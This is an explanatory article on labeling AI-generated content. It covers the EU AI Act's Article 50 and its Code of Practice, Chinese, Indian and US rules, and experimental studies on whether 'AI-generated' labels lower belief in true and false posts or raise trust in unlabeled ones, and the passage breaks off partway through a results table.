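# Does labeling AI-generated content help, or does it erode trust in true content?

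## What must be labeled, and what are the labels meant to achieve?

An AI label is a notice that artificial intelligence produced or altered a text, image, recording or video. China has required such labels on much online content since September 2025, India since February 2026 and the European Union since August 2026. Lawmakers reason that people are harder to fool when they know how a post was made. Critics worry that people will draw the wrong conclusions from labels. In experiments, labeling some posts "AI-generated" has made people believe true labeled posts less and false unlabeled posts more.

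Veracity is whether the claim made with a picture is true, and authenticity is whether the picture records something that happened. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports that a river flooded a town overnight, but it had no photographer there, so it runs the story with a realistic AI-generated picture of streets under water. The claim is true even though the picture isn't authentic. An authentic picture can also accompany a false claim, as when someone posts a real photograph of a 2010 flood and says it was taken last night.

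An "AI-generated" label is process-based, meaning that it concerns how someone made the content. It would be accurate on the flood picture. A harm-based label, such as "Misleading" or "False", warns that content may deceive or is untrue, and it would be debatable at best on an accurate flood report. A reader may mistake the first kind of label for the second and conclude from "AI-generated" that there was no flood. The old photograph with the false caption gets no AI label because nobody used AI to make it.

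All of these are visible labels, shown on or beside a post. A machine-readable mark is a signal in the file, such as metadata or an invisible watermark, that software can read but viewers cannot see. If the newspaper's website never checks the file for a mark, the flood picture could carry one and still appear without a label. An editor could also type a label by hand for a picture that has no mark. European law makes marking and labeling separate duties and assigns them to different parties.

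### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains the law's transparency rules. Its current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, distinguishes providers from deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. Deployers use such a system professionally. For the flood picture, the provider is the company behind the image generator and the deployer is the newspaper, not the employee who typed the prompt.

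The law requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on the synthetic audio, images, video and text their systems generate. They must also give others a way to detect that the content is artificial, with results people can understand. The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for cost. Standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the user's material need no mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also exclude source code, very short outputs such as single words, and traffic that passes only between machines.

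Deployers have to label only deepfakes and certain published texts. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that resembles "existing" people, things, places or events and that someone would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic face of an invented person can qualify, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot. The definition applies regardless of the deployer's intentions.

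On a plain reading, the word "or" in that definition means the newspaper must label the flood picture, which looks like an authentic record but is not one, even though every sentence of the story is true. Context can change whether a label is required. The Commission gives the example of a television presenter who walks through mountains in front of an AI-manipulated animation of shrinking glaciers. This is not a deepfake, presumably because viewers understand the animation as an illustration. A newspaper would have a harder time arguing that about a photorealistic picture at the top of a news report.

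People must be able to perceive the label without tools or extra clicks, no later than when they first encounter the content. Deployers therefore cannot rely on the invisible mark in the file alone.

The duty is narrower for text. It applies when someone publishes AI-generated or manipulated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, which the European Commission takes to include politics, public health and consumer safety, among many other topics. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text, or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility. The Commission interprets this to mean that the review must address the substance of the text and include at least fact-checking, so a spell-check is not enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

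So the newspaper may publish an AI-written account of the flood without a notice, provided an editor checked it, but the picture above it needs one. An editor who takes responsibility for a text vouches for its accuracy, and lawmakers accepted that as a substitute for disclosing how it was produced. They made no such exception for pictures, so the image must be labeled even if an editor confirms that the water really did reach the windowsills.

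Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in artistic, creative, satirical and fictional works, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This lighter rule applies only if the work's character is evident to the audience, and the European Commission treats content that both informs and entertains as informative. A manipulated image that mocks a politician's decisions can qualify for the lighter rule, but a realistic AI-generated video of Holocaust scenes shared on social media does not.

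Private individuals do not have to label AI-generated content if their use of AI is purely personal and non-professional. The scope of this exemption was unclear for a while, and Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, thought the draft guidelines might require labels from individuals who publish deepfakes on matters of public interest. The final guidelines of July 2026 exclude deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and that circulate on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional and must label.

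This leaves a sizable gap. A political consultancy that fabricates a video of a mayor accepting a bribe has to label it. But if a retiree makes the same video without being paid, Article 50 does not require anyone to label it, because neither the retiree nor a platform that only distributes what others have made is a deployer. The company behind the video generator must still mark the file, but whether viewers learn of the mark depends largely on the platform. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and to help people detect such content. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, adds some pressure on the largest ones. It lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video, whatever tool produced them, among the steps these platforms may take against systemic risks.

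Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. Nobody has to label older deepfakes retroactively, but a text on public affairs that a company generated before August and publishes afterwards does need a label. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU has final authority to interpret Article 50.

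### The Code of Practice and its icons

A voluntary code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, sets out how a company should do all this. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, research, civil society and governments, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The code has one part for providers and one for deployers, and a company can sign either. On 8 and 9 July the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, judged the code adequate. Signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance. As Reed Smith (2026) explains, authorities will check signatories against the code and may count adherence in their favor when setting a fine, while companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means.

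According to the provider part, no single technique yet does everything the law demands. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that providers generally need at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata plus a watermark. Plain text, which cannot carry metadata, needs only one layer, and passages under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) need no watermark. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that people can check a picture without trying every company's tool.

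The code offers deployers three optional EU icons: one for fully AI-generated content, one for content modified by AI, and a basic icon to combine with a second, interactive layer of information. An early draft would have required deployers to classify their content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", but the final version does not. User tests in several member states found that people noticed and understood the icons better when a word such as "modified" appeared beside the symbol. However, noticing a label doesn't necessarily help people judge a post well. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* also notes that deployers who use an icon can still fall short of the law.

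By 18 November 2026, the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026). Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the provider part but not the deployer part. The deployer list is longer and more varied, and includes news sites, advertising agencies, Lufthansa, Getty Images and the National Bank of Romania. The largest AI developers have thus committed mainly to marks that viewers cannot see, though some also run their own labeling programs. Meta announced its program in February 2024. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) presents the signature as a continuation of that program.

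### China, India and the United States

China acted earlier, and its rules are broader. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued labeling measures and a mandatory technical standard on 14 March 2025, and both took effect on 1 September, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). The measures, as translated in ETO AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They distinguish "explicit" labels, which users perceive, from "implicit" labels in the file's data. Article 4, as translated in Sidley's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires explicit labels for the kinds of service that an earlier regulation on synthetic media lists as ones that may confuse or mislead the public. Companies adapted quickly.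 For example, Zhipu AI's chatbot now shows users an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to text they copy, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

The Chinese measures differ most from Europe's rules in what they require of platforms. Under Article 6, a platform must check each uploaded file for the implicit label and add a visible notice if it finds one. If the file has no such label, the platform must mark the content as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares it synthetic, or as suspected AI-generated when the platform detects other traces of AI. The retired neighbor's video of the mayor would, at least in principle, get a label.

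In October 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology proposed requiring more conspicuous labels, which would cover at least a tenth of an image's visible area or run through the first tenth of an audio clip. The final rules, which the government notified on 10 February 2026 and brought into force ten days later, dropped the one-tenth formula but still required prominent labels and lasting embedded metadata for synthetic audio and visual content. They also required large social media platforms to ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and to check the answer.

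The US federal government never imposed a general labeling duty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to study methods for authenticating, labeling and detecting synthetic content and to prepare guidance for federal agencies, but it did not require private publishers to label anything. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated deepfakes mainly as a problem for court evidence, and in December 2025 he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

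That left the states, above all California. The California AI Transparency Act of 2024 applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free detection tool and embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce, but they only have to give users the option of a visible label. Assembly Bill 853, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, moved the start to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It also requires large platforms, from 2027, to show users the provenance data they find in files, and makers of cameras and other recording devices, from 2028, to offer an option to embed such data at the moment of capture.

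### The case for labels

The simplest argument for labels is that people are entitled to know. When the EU's code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read (European Commission, 2026). On this view, a label is justified even if it achieves nothing else. It tells the reader of the flood story something true about the picture, and treats them as someone who can handle knowing it.

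The public seems to agree. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 76% of US adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text, and that 53% had little or no confidence that they could. Ipsos's *AI Monitor* for 2025, a survey in 30 countries, found that large majorities wanted products and services that use AI to disclose it. The Ipsos question is only loosely relevant to labels because it is about products rather than posts. The Pew result is evidence that people want to be able to recognize AI content, but it doesn't establish that labels work, since a person may want a label and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

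One can also ask why a law should require labels for AI use and not for other facts about a post. A reader would surely like to know that the "overnight" flood photograph dates from 2010, that the witness in a video is a paid actor, or that an anonymous account belongs to a lobbying firm. If the law singles out AI, readers may reasonably infer that AI use is the fact that matters most. Defenders can answer that AI differs in scale, since staging a fake flood with actors and hoses was always possible but expensive. *Recital 133* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the preamble in which EU lawmakers gave their reasons for the AI Act, refers to large quantities of synthetic content that people find increasingly hard to tell from authentic content, and to the resulting risks of fraud, impersonation and manipulation.

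Another argument for labeling doesn't depend on readers, because machine-readable marks help platforms, journalists and investigators find and trace synthetic content. Lawmakers had this use in mind too, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 136* ties the marking and disclosure duties to very large platforms' obligation to identify and reduce systemic risks, including those to elections. A platform could use a mark to send the bribery video to a fact-checker, or to find a thousand variants of it, without showing users a label. Under the EU's code, fact-checkers, news media and independent researchers get free access to the detectors. The argument for machine-readable marks would still hold if visible labels did more harm than good, as long as enough files carry marks and the marks stay in place.

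The most politically influential argument for labels is that they protect people from deception. It is strongest when the main question is whether a recording is authentic. If AI generated the recording of a daughter's voice asking for money, the daughter did not make that call. Likewise, an AI-generated video of a mayor taking a bribe is not evidence that the bribe happened. In such cases, knowing that AI made the content leads people almost directly to the right conclusion, and a timely label could save someone's savings or reputation. Fraudsters will not label their own fakes, so the protection has to come from marks that software on the victim's side can read, or from honest companies that label their output before someone else misuses it.

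The inference fails for the flood picture. The label is correct, but readers can't tell from it whether the town flooded. The European Commission wants Article 50 both to reduce deception and to safeguard trust in the information people receive, and these aims can conflict for this kind of content. If labels made people doubt everything that carried one, people would believe fewer fakes but also fewer true reports. To serve both aims, labels would have to reduce belief in false posts more than in true ones.

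## Do labels change belief in the posts that carry them?

In most experiments, an "AI-generated" label slightly reduces belief in a post, by about as much for true posts as for false ones. The most detailed evidence comes from *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024). In its first experiment, 1,976 Americans each saw 16 news headlines formatted as Facebook posts, with a picture but no source. Half the stories were true and came from mainstream outlets, and half were false and came from fact-checking sites. For each story, participants saw either the original headline or one that ChatGPT had written from the article. Some participants rated the claim's accuracy on a scale from 1 to 6, and the rest rated how likely they would be to share it.

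Altay and Gilardi divided the participants at random into five groups:

- no labels on any headline;
- "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on all eight AI-written headlines;
- the same label on only four of the eight, as on a platform that misses some;
- the label on four AI-written headlines and, by mistake, on four human-written ones;
- no AI labels, but a "False" label on every false headline.

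When all the AI-written headlines were labeled, their combined accuracy and sharing ratings fell by 0.17 points, about equally for true and false headlines. That drop is small compared with the difference in accuracy ratings between true and false headlines, which was 1.32 points in favor of true ones. But without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals, and the label removed nearly all of that advantage by lowering accuracy ratings by 0.21 points.

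The label had a similar effect on human-written headlines that carried it by mistake, lowering their ratings by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on which unlabeled headlines they were compared with. Participants were evidently reacting to the label rather than the writing.

The "False" label had a much larger effect, 0.56 points. Altay and Gilardi convert this to 9.33 percentage points, compared with 2.66 for the AI label. So the AI label lowers people's ratings of a headline, but they don't take "AI-generated" to mean "False". The 2.66 figure combines accuracy and sharing; perceived accuracy alone fell by 3.66 percentage points in this experiment and by 2 in the next one. They detected no effect on unlabeled headlines or on general trust in news.

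Similar results predate ChatGPT. In *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less* (2022), Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues showed 4,034 Americans real headlines, some true and some false, with a tag naming either a human or an "AI reporter" as the writer. The AI tag lowered belief in both true and false headlines. Altay and Gilardi convert the drop to 1.9 percentage points when each person saw only one kind of tag and 3.63 when each person saw both.

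### What readers think the label means

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment had 3,003 participants in the United States and Britain, some of whom were given a definition of "AI-generated". In the mildest definition, a journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style. In a stronger one, AI wrote a first draft from sources the journalist supplied. In the strongest, AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

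The label lowered ratings by about 0.10 points among people who got no definition and by 0.08 among those who got the strongest one. Under the other two definitions, any effect was too small to distinguish from zero. People who got no definition thus responded much like those told that AI did everything. Altay and Gilardi asked the group without a definition what the label meant, and that group agreed most with "AI wrote the whole article".

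Europe's rules partly avoid this problem for text. Article 50 exempts edited text, so the texts that need a label are mostly unreviewed, and a reader who assumes that nobody supervised them will often be right. However, a publisher that labels a lightly edited article out of caution risks making readers believe it less than they should. The exemption also doesn't cover pictures, so a label on the illustration in a carefully checked flood report may lead readers to assume that nobody supervised the report.

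### When an equal drop helps and when it hurts

Suppose a label lowers belief by *d* percentage points in every post that carries it, true or false. Doubting a false post is an improvement and doubting a true one is a loss. The average net gain in correct belief per labeled post is therefore:

*d* × (share of labeled posts that are false − share that are true)

If *d* is 2.66 and 30% of labeled posts are false, the result is 2.66 × (0.3 − 0.7), a loss of about 1.1 points. If 80% are false, it is 2.66 × (0.8 − 0.2), a gain of about 1.6 points. The result is zero when half the labeled posts are false. Changing *d* changes the size of the gain or loss but not this break-even point.

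The "False" label does better in this calculation because it goes only on false posts. If fact-checkers found every false post and never flagged a true one, the gain in the 30% case would be 9.33 × 0.3 = 2.8 points. Fact-checkers can't be that accurate, and AI labels are appealing partly because a platform can apply them without knowing what is true.

Even in the 80% case, people don't become better at telling true claims from false ones (discernment). They believe every labeled post a little less, which makes their beliefs more accurate overall because most of those posts are false. The same label can therefore look good or bad depending on which posts one counts. In its literature review, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two experiments both as evidence that labels can help against misinformation and as evidence of their drawbacks.

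The formula gives equal weight to doubting a truth and believing a falsehood. Someone who thinks believing a falsehood is three times as bad would multiply the false share by three, which turns the loss of 1.1 in the 30% case into a gain of about 0.5. For a flood warning, doubting the truth might well deserve more weight, since people who doubt a true warning may stay in their homes.

### Wording

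A label that lowered belief in false posts more than in true ones would ease the trade-off, and perhaps better wording could do that. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared several wordings in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One post suggested that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. Participants said how likely they were to share or otherwise engage with the post, answered unrelated questions, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

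In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), "False" by 0.23, and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label saying both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Combining the two messages helped, but there was no sign that either strengthened the other's effect.

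The gap between "False" and "AI-Generated" was much narrower here than for Altay and Gilardi's headlines, and it could be due to chance. The results probably differ because of the type of material labeled. Learning that ChatGPT wrote a headline about a strike is no reason to think the strike didn't happen. But a picture of a supposed event is evidence that it happened, and people lose that evidence when they learn the picture is synthetic.

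The "AI-Generated" label had almost no effect on intended engagement. Willingness to share fell by 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero, and the results for liking, commenting and looking for more information were similar. In the first experiment, the labels that didn't mention AI reduced intended sharing and liking. People may share a picture because it's funny or striking, whether or not they believe it, and they may act differently on a real platform than they say they would in a survey.

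These experiments can't show whether labels reduce belief in true content, because every image in them was misleading and any drop in belief counted as a success. A participant who saw through the Buddhism claim would give the same answer as one who would doubt anything with a label. Distinguishing the two would require putting the same labels on true posts. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for research on images that don't mislead. The survey in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), however, pairs AI-generated pictures with both true and false claims.

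### Deepfakes that work despite a warning

A fabricated video of a mayor taking a bribe seems like the easiest case for labels, and Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a very similar one in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They filmed an actor as John Carter, a fictional local official who admits to taking a bribe, and made a deepfake of the same scene. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 for "impossible to say".

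In the second of their three experiments, people who saw the deepfake without a warning rated their belief in Carter's guilt at 2.14 on average. Those who were first warned that this particular video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video" averaged 0.62, and viewers of the control version averaged −0.29. The deepfake therefore raised belief in his guilt by 2.43 points without the warning and by 0.91 with it, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect.

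The videos still influenced many people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who got the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 relied on its content to conclude that Carter was guilty. The third experiment used a video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, and half of those who accepted that it was fake also relied on it.

The warning also lowered guilt ratings for the genuine recording. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely described it as a deepfake in the second experiment, the average rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a warning. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also lowered ratings for both versions, although it didn't make people more likely to think the video in front of them was fake. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from general doubt rather than a judgment about a particular video.

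It is unclear how far this applies to real scandals. The experimental groups were small, with 34 to 48 people each in the second experiment. Carter was fictional, and participants knew almost nothing else about him, so some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge. A voter judging a real mayor could look for other reports or a denial.

A larger experiment, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, also suggests that people can recognize a fake without fully discounting it. A warning made participants much more likely to call a video fake, but it had a smaller effect in lowering how reliable they thought the video was. The effect sizes, measured by partial eta squared, were 0.18 for calling the video fake and 0.06 for perceived reliability.

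### Belief and persuasion

Labels may do even less to weaken a persuasive argument. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after they read a message in its favor. GPT-4o wrote the messages in 2024, and the researchers corrected any factual errors by hand. They told participants that the author was an "expert AI model" or a human policy expert, or told them nothing about the author.

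The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made no detectable difference compared with no label. Given the margin of error, the label could have reduced this effect by at most about 1.7 points, or a bit more than a sixth. Most participants had accepted what they read about the author, so inattention doesn't explain the lack of a detectable difference.

Part of the conflict with the headline experiments comes from measuring different outcomes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, measured belief and policy support in the same people. Their random sample of 3,861 British adults makes the results easier to generalize than those from volunteer panels. Everyone read an article about universal basic income in the style of a BBC News page, and for half of them it ended with a notice that ChatGPT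 had generated it. The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but left support for the policy unchanged. Readers may have thought a little less of the article but found its argument just as good, or their views on welfare may have been too settled for one article to change.

That explanation is incomplete, because Gallegos and colleagues found no effect on perceived accuracy either. One possible explanation is that people penalize AI mainly when they compare it with human work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with human-written Airbnb profiles, in which attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. The larger drop that Longoni and colleagues found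 when people saw both kinds of tag fits this pattern. But Wang and colleagues' participants read a single article and still rated it lower, so comparison can't fully explain the penalty.

The word "expert" is a likelier explanation, because it may have cancelled the suspicion that a plain AI label arouses. The messages also relied on evidence, which tends to persuade people whoever the author is. Familiarity with AI may also matter. When Wang and colleagues first gave people a short explanation of generative AI, the label's accuracy penalty shrank by 0.16 points, which implies a drop of roughly 0.08 with the explanation and 0.24 without it. Gallegos and colleagues recruited from Prolific, an online panel whose members tend to know AI-generated text well, but Altay and Gilardi also used Prolific and found a penalty.

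### A label that made misinformation more believable

The most troubling result comes from a study in China, Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks*, in the *Journal of Science Communication*. They had GPT-4 write eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated debunked rumors. Each of 433 participants rated all eight posts, some of which were randomly chosen to carry a red notice at the top that read "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.209 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of the misinformation.

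Under the formula, such a label does harm whatever the mix of true and false posts. Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, while accurate science loses the authority of a human expert. They also point to more favorable attitudes toward AI in China. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment didn't test the first directly and couldn't test the second without a Western comparison group. Participants with more negative attitudes toward AI did penalize accurate posts more heavily.

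Another possible explanation is that the notice made people less sure of their own judgment, which would move their answers toward the middle of the scale. Lin and Zhang used a pretest to select accurate posts that readers already found credible (above 3.5) and false ones that they mostly didn't (between 1.5 and 2.5), so this shift would lower ratings of true posts and raise ratings of false ones. One experiment with eight posts on two topics is weak evidence that AI labels generally promote falsehoods, but it does make it unsafe to assume that the small, equal drop found in American and British samples holds everywhere.

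### What disclosure costs a news outlet

Labels can also lower trust in the news outlets that use them. Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, showed 1,483 Americans one of three articles that a start-up's AI system had produced, under the name of an invented outlet. A label disclosing the use of AI lowered trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but didn't change ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness. The loss of trust was concentrated among people who trusted the news most to begin with and knew most about how journalists work, perhaps because they had the most faith in human editors. Yet more than 80% of participants wanted outlets to disclose their use of AI.

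A loss of trust does not necessarily reduce readership. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested a case similar to that of the flood picture. They gave 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California with either the original news photograph or a nearly identical AI-generated image, with or without a credit or AI label. When offered the outlet's newsletter, between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group signed up, and neither the AI image nor the label made a meaningful difference.

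People's beliefs about the image were more closely linked to their choice. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was the real photograph. Of those who saw that photograph without a credit, 47.2% thought AI had made it. Adena and colleagues interpret the lower sign-up rate as a penalty for suspected AI use. But they didn't assign these beliefs at random, and people who already distrust an outlet may be more likely both to suspect its pictures and to refuse its newsletter.

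An outlet can reduce the penalty for disclosure by listing its sources. When Toff and Simon added a list of the sources behind the AI-generated article, most of the loss of trust disappeared. The list gave readers a way to check the reporting, which an AI label alone does not. The newspaper with the flood picture could likewise label the image and link to the emergency services' reports of the flood, although Toff and Simon tested only text.

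## Do labels change belief in everything else?

Labels can also change what people believe about posts that don't carry them. Researchers first found this with fact-checks. When some false headlines carry a warning, people are slightly more likely to believe the false headlines that don't. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this pattern in *The Implied Truth Effect* and showed that it can occur without any mistake in reasoning.

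Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a probability *p* of being true, and that fact-checkers have checked a share *c* of all headlines. Suppose also that the checkers never err and put a warning on every false headline they check. A true headline then never carries a warning, and a false one lacks a warning only if nobody checked it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the probability that a headline without a warning is true:

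*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

If *p* is 0.5 and the checkers have covered half of all headlines, the result is 0.67. If they have covered only a tenth, it is 0.53. Belief still rises in the full model, which allows for mistakes by the checkers. But if the checkers also mark the headlines they find to be true, a headline lacks a mark only when nobody has checked it. The factor (1 − *c*) then applies to true and false headlines alike and cancels out, so a missing mark leaves the reader's belief at *p*.

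Two experiments supported this. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. Compared with a group that saw no notices, this group rated the labeled headlines 0.032 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and the unlabeled ones 0.011 higher. The increase was about the same for true and false unlabeled headlines.

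The second experiment involved 1,568 people who were willing to share political content. The researchers told them that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no stamps and would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. A second group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. They would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines, but 36.2% of the false ones without a stamp. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true headlines, and would consider sharing 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, slightly fewer than the group that saw no stamps.

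People who saw only "FALSE" stamps had good reason to trust the other headlines more. Of the 20 headlines without a stamp, 16 were true, compared with half of the full set. But people couldn't tell which four were false. On these figures, stamps would increase the overall sharing of false headlines if fact-checkers caught fewer than about a third of them.

### What a missing AI label implies

An AI label describes how content was made, so people can infer less from its absence than from the absence of a "False" label. If they trust the fact-checkers to be thorough, they can conclude that a claim with no "False" label is probably true, whereas a missing AI label suggests at most that a picture is probably a real photograph. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* called this second inference, a possible side effect of labeling, the "implied un-manipulated effect", and researchers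 now call it the implied authenticity effect.

Inferring that the claim is also true goes a step further and is often a mistake. The 2010 flood photograph is authentic and correctly unlabeled, but its caption is false. The "TRUE" stamp therefore has no exact counterpart here, since a credential showing that a camera took the picture would be accurate even on that photograph.

When a platform labels some AI-made posts, a viewer who knows how common such posts are and what share get labeled should trust unlabeled posts somewhat more than before. Suppose 20 of 100 posts are AI-made and the platform labels a third of those 20. About 13 AI-made posts remain among the 93 without a label, so the chance that an unlabeled post is AI-made is 14%, compared with 20% for any post before labels were introduced.

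A viewer who thinks the platform labels nine-tenths of AI-made posts would expect only two AI-made posts among the 82 unlabeled ones, or 2.4%. This viewer's estimate has fallen from 20% to 2.4%, when the evidence supported a drop only to 14%. The harm comes from overestimating coverage, the share of AI-made content that carries a label. Overestimates seem likely where a platform announces a labeling program without saying how much it misses. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes an audit that found major platforms applied labels inconsistently. A viewer who instead thinks the platform labels only a tenth of AI-made posts would estimate 18% and be slightly too suspicious.

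The example assumes that the platform misses AI-made posts at random, which is optimistic, since people who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid a label. Suppose five of the 20 AI-made posts are deceptive and none of them gets a label. Those five make up 5% of all posts but 5.4% of the unlabeled ones. An unlabeled post is then less likely than the average post to be AI-made, but slightly more likely to be both AI-made and deceptive.

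### Direct tests

The evidence that AI labels change belief in unlabeled content is mixed, and the effects found so far are small. Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in ratings of unlabeled headlines in either of their two experiments. In the second, those ratings rose by 0.04 points on a six-point scale, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.11. The label's direct effect in that experiment was also 0.11 points, so the result is compatible with no spillover and with a spillover as large as the direct effect. In the first experiment, even "False" labels did not significantly change ratings of unlabeled true headlines, which suggests that the design may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect of the size Pennycook and colleagues found.

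A spillover did appear with pictures. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six contained authentic news photographs, and six contained images that fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated or altered. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants said whether they thought the event in each picture had happened.

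Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labeled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their effects may have been similar because the "Misleading" label also mentioned AI in its explanatory text. The perceived authenticity of unlabeled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The increase was 0.024 for authentic photographs and 0.011 for unlabeled AI images, and only the first was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to establish that these increases differ, but if they do, much of the spillover is beneficial because it restored trust in authentic photographs.

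If labels lower belief in each labeled AI image by 0.09 and raise belief in each unlabeled one by 0.019, they reduce belief in AI images overall as long as the platform labels more than about 17% of them. This is a rough estimate, since the spillover to unlabeled images presumably depends on how complete people think the labeling is. The participants were also young (31 on average) and unusually skilled at using the internet.

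*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports similar results from a much larger sample of 11,044 people, who evaluated political news posts in two experiments. When only some AI images had labels, people perceived unlabeled content as more authentic. The labels also lowered belief in true claims that accompanied labeled images.

Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found that labels had almost no total effect on belief in unlabeled AI-generated political images. They attribute this to two effects that cancel out. Seeing labels leads people to infer that an unlabeled image is more likely to be authentic, but it also makes them more suspicious of images in general. This could explain why spillovers vary so much between experiments, since a different mix of posts or a different wording could make one effect larger than the other. The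 total could also be near zero because both effects are small.

### Four combinations of image and claim

Most of these tests measure whether people think an image is authentic. To find out whether labels lead people to believe false claims, researchers have to vary the image and the claim separately. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues did this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, with 1,354 participants from the United States and the EU. Everyone saw the same 24 posts and said whether they believed each claim. There were six posts for each combination of image (human-made or AI-generated) and claim (true or false).

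One group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For the third group, two of the six posts in each combination were mislabeled, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that didn't.

| Image and claim | Example | Effect of labels on belief |
|---|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England | Lower |
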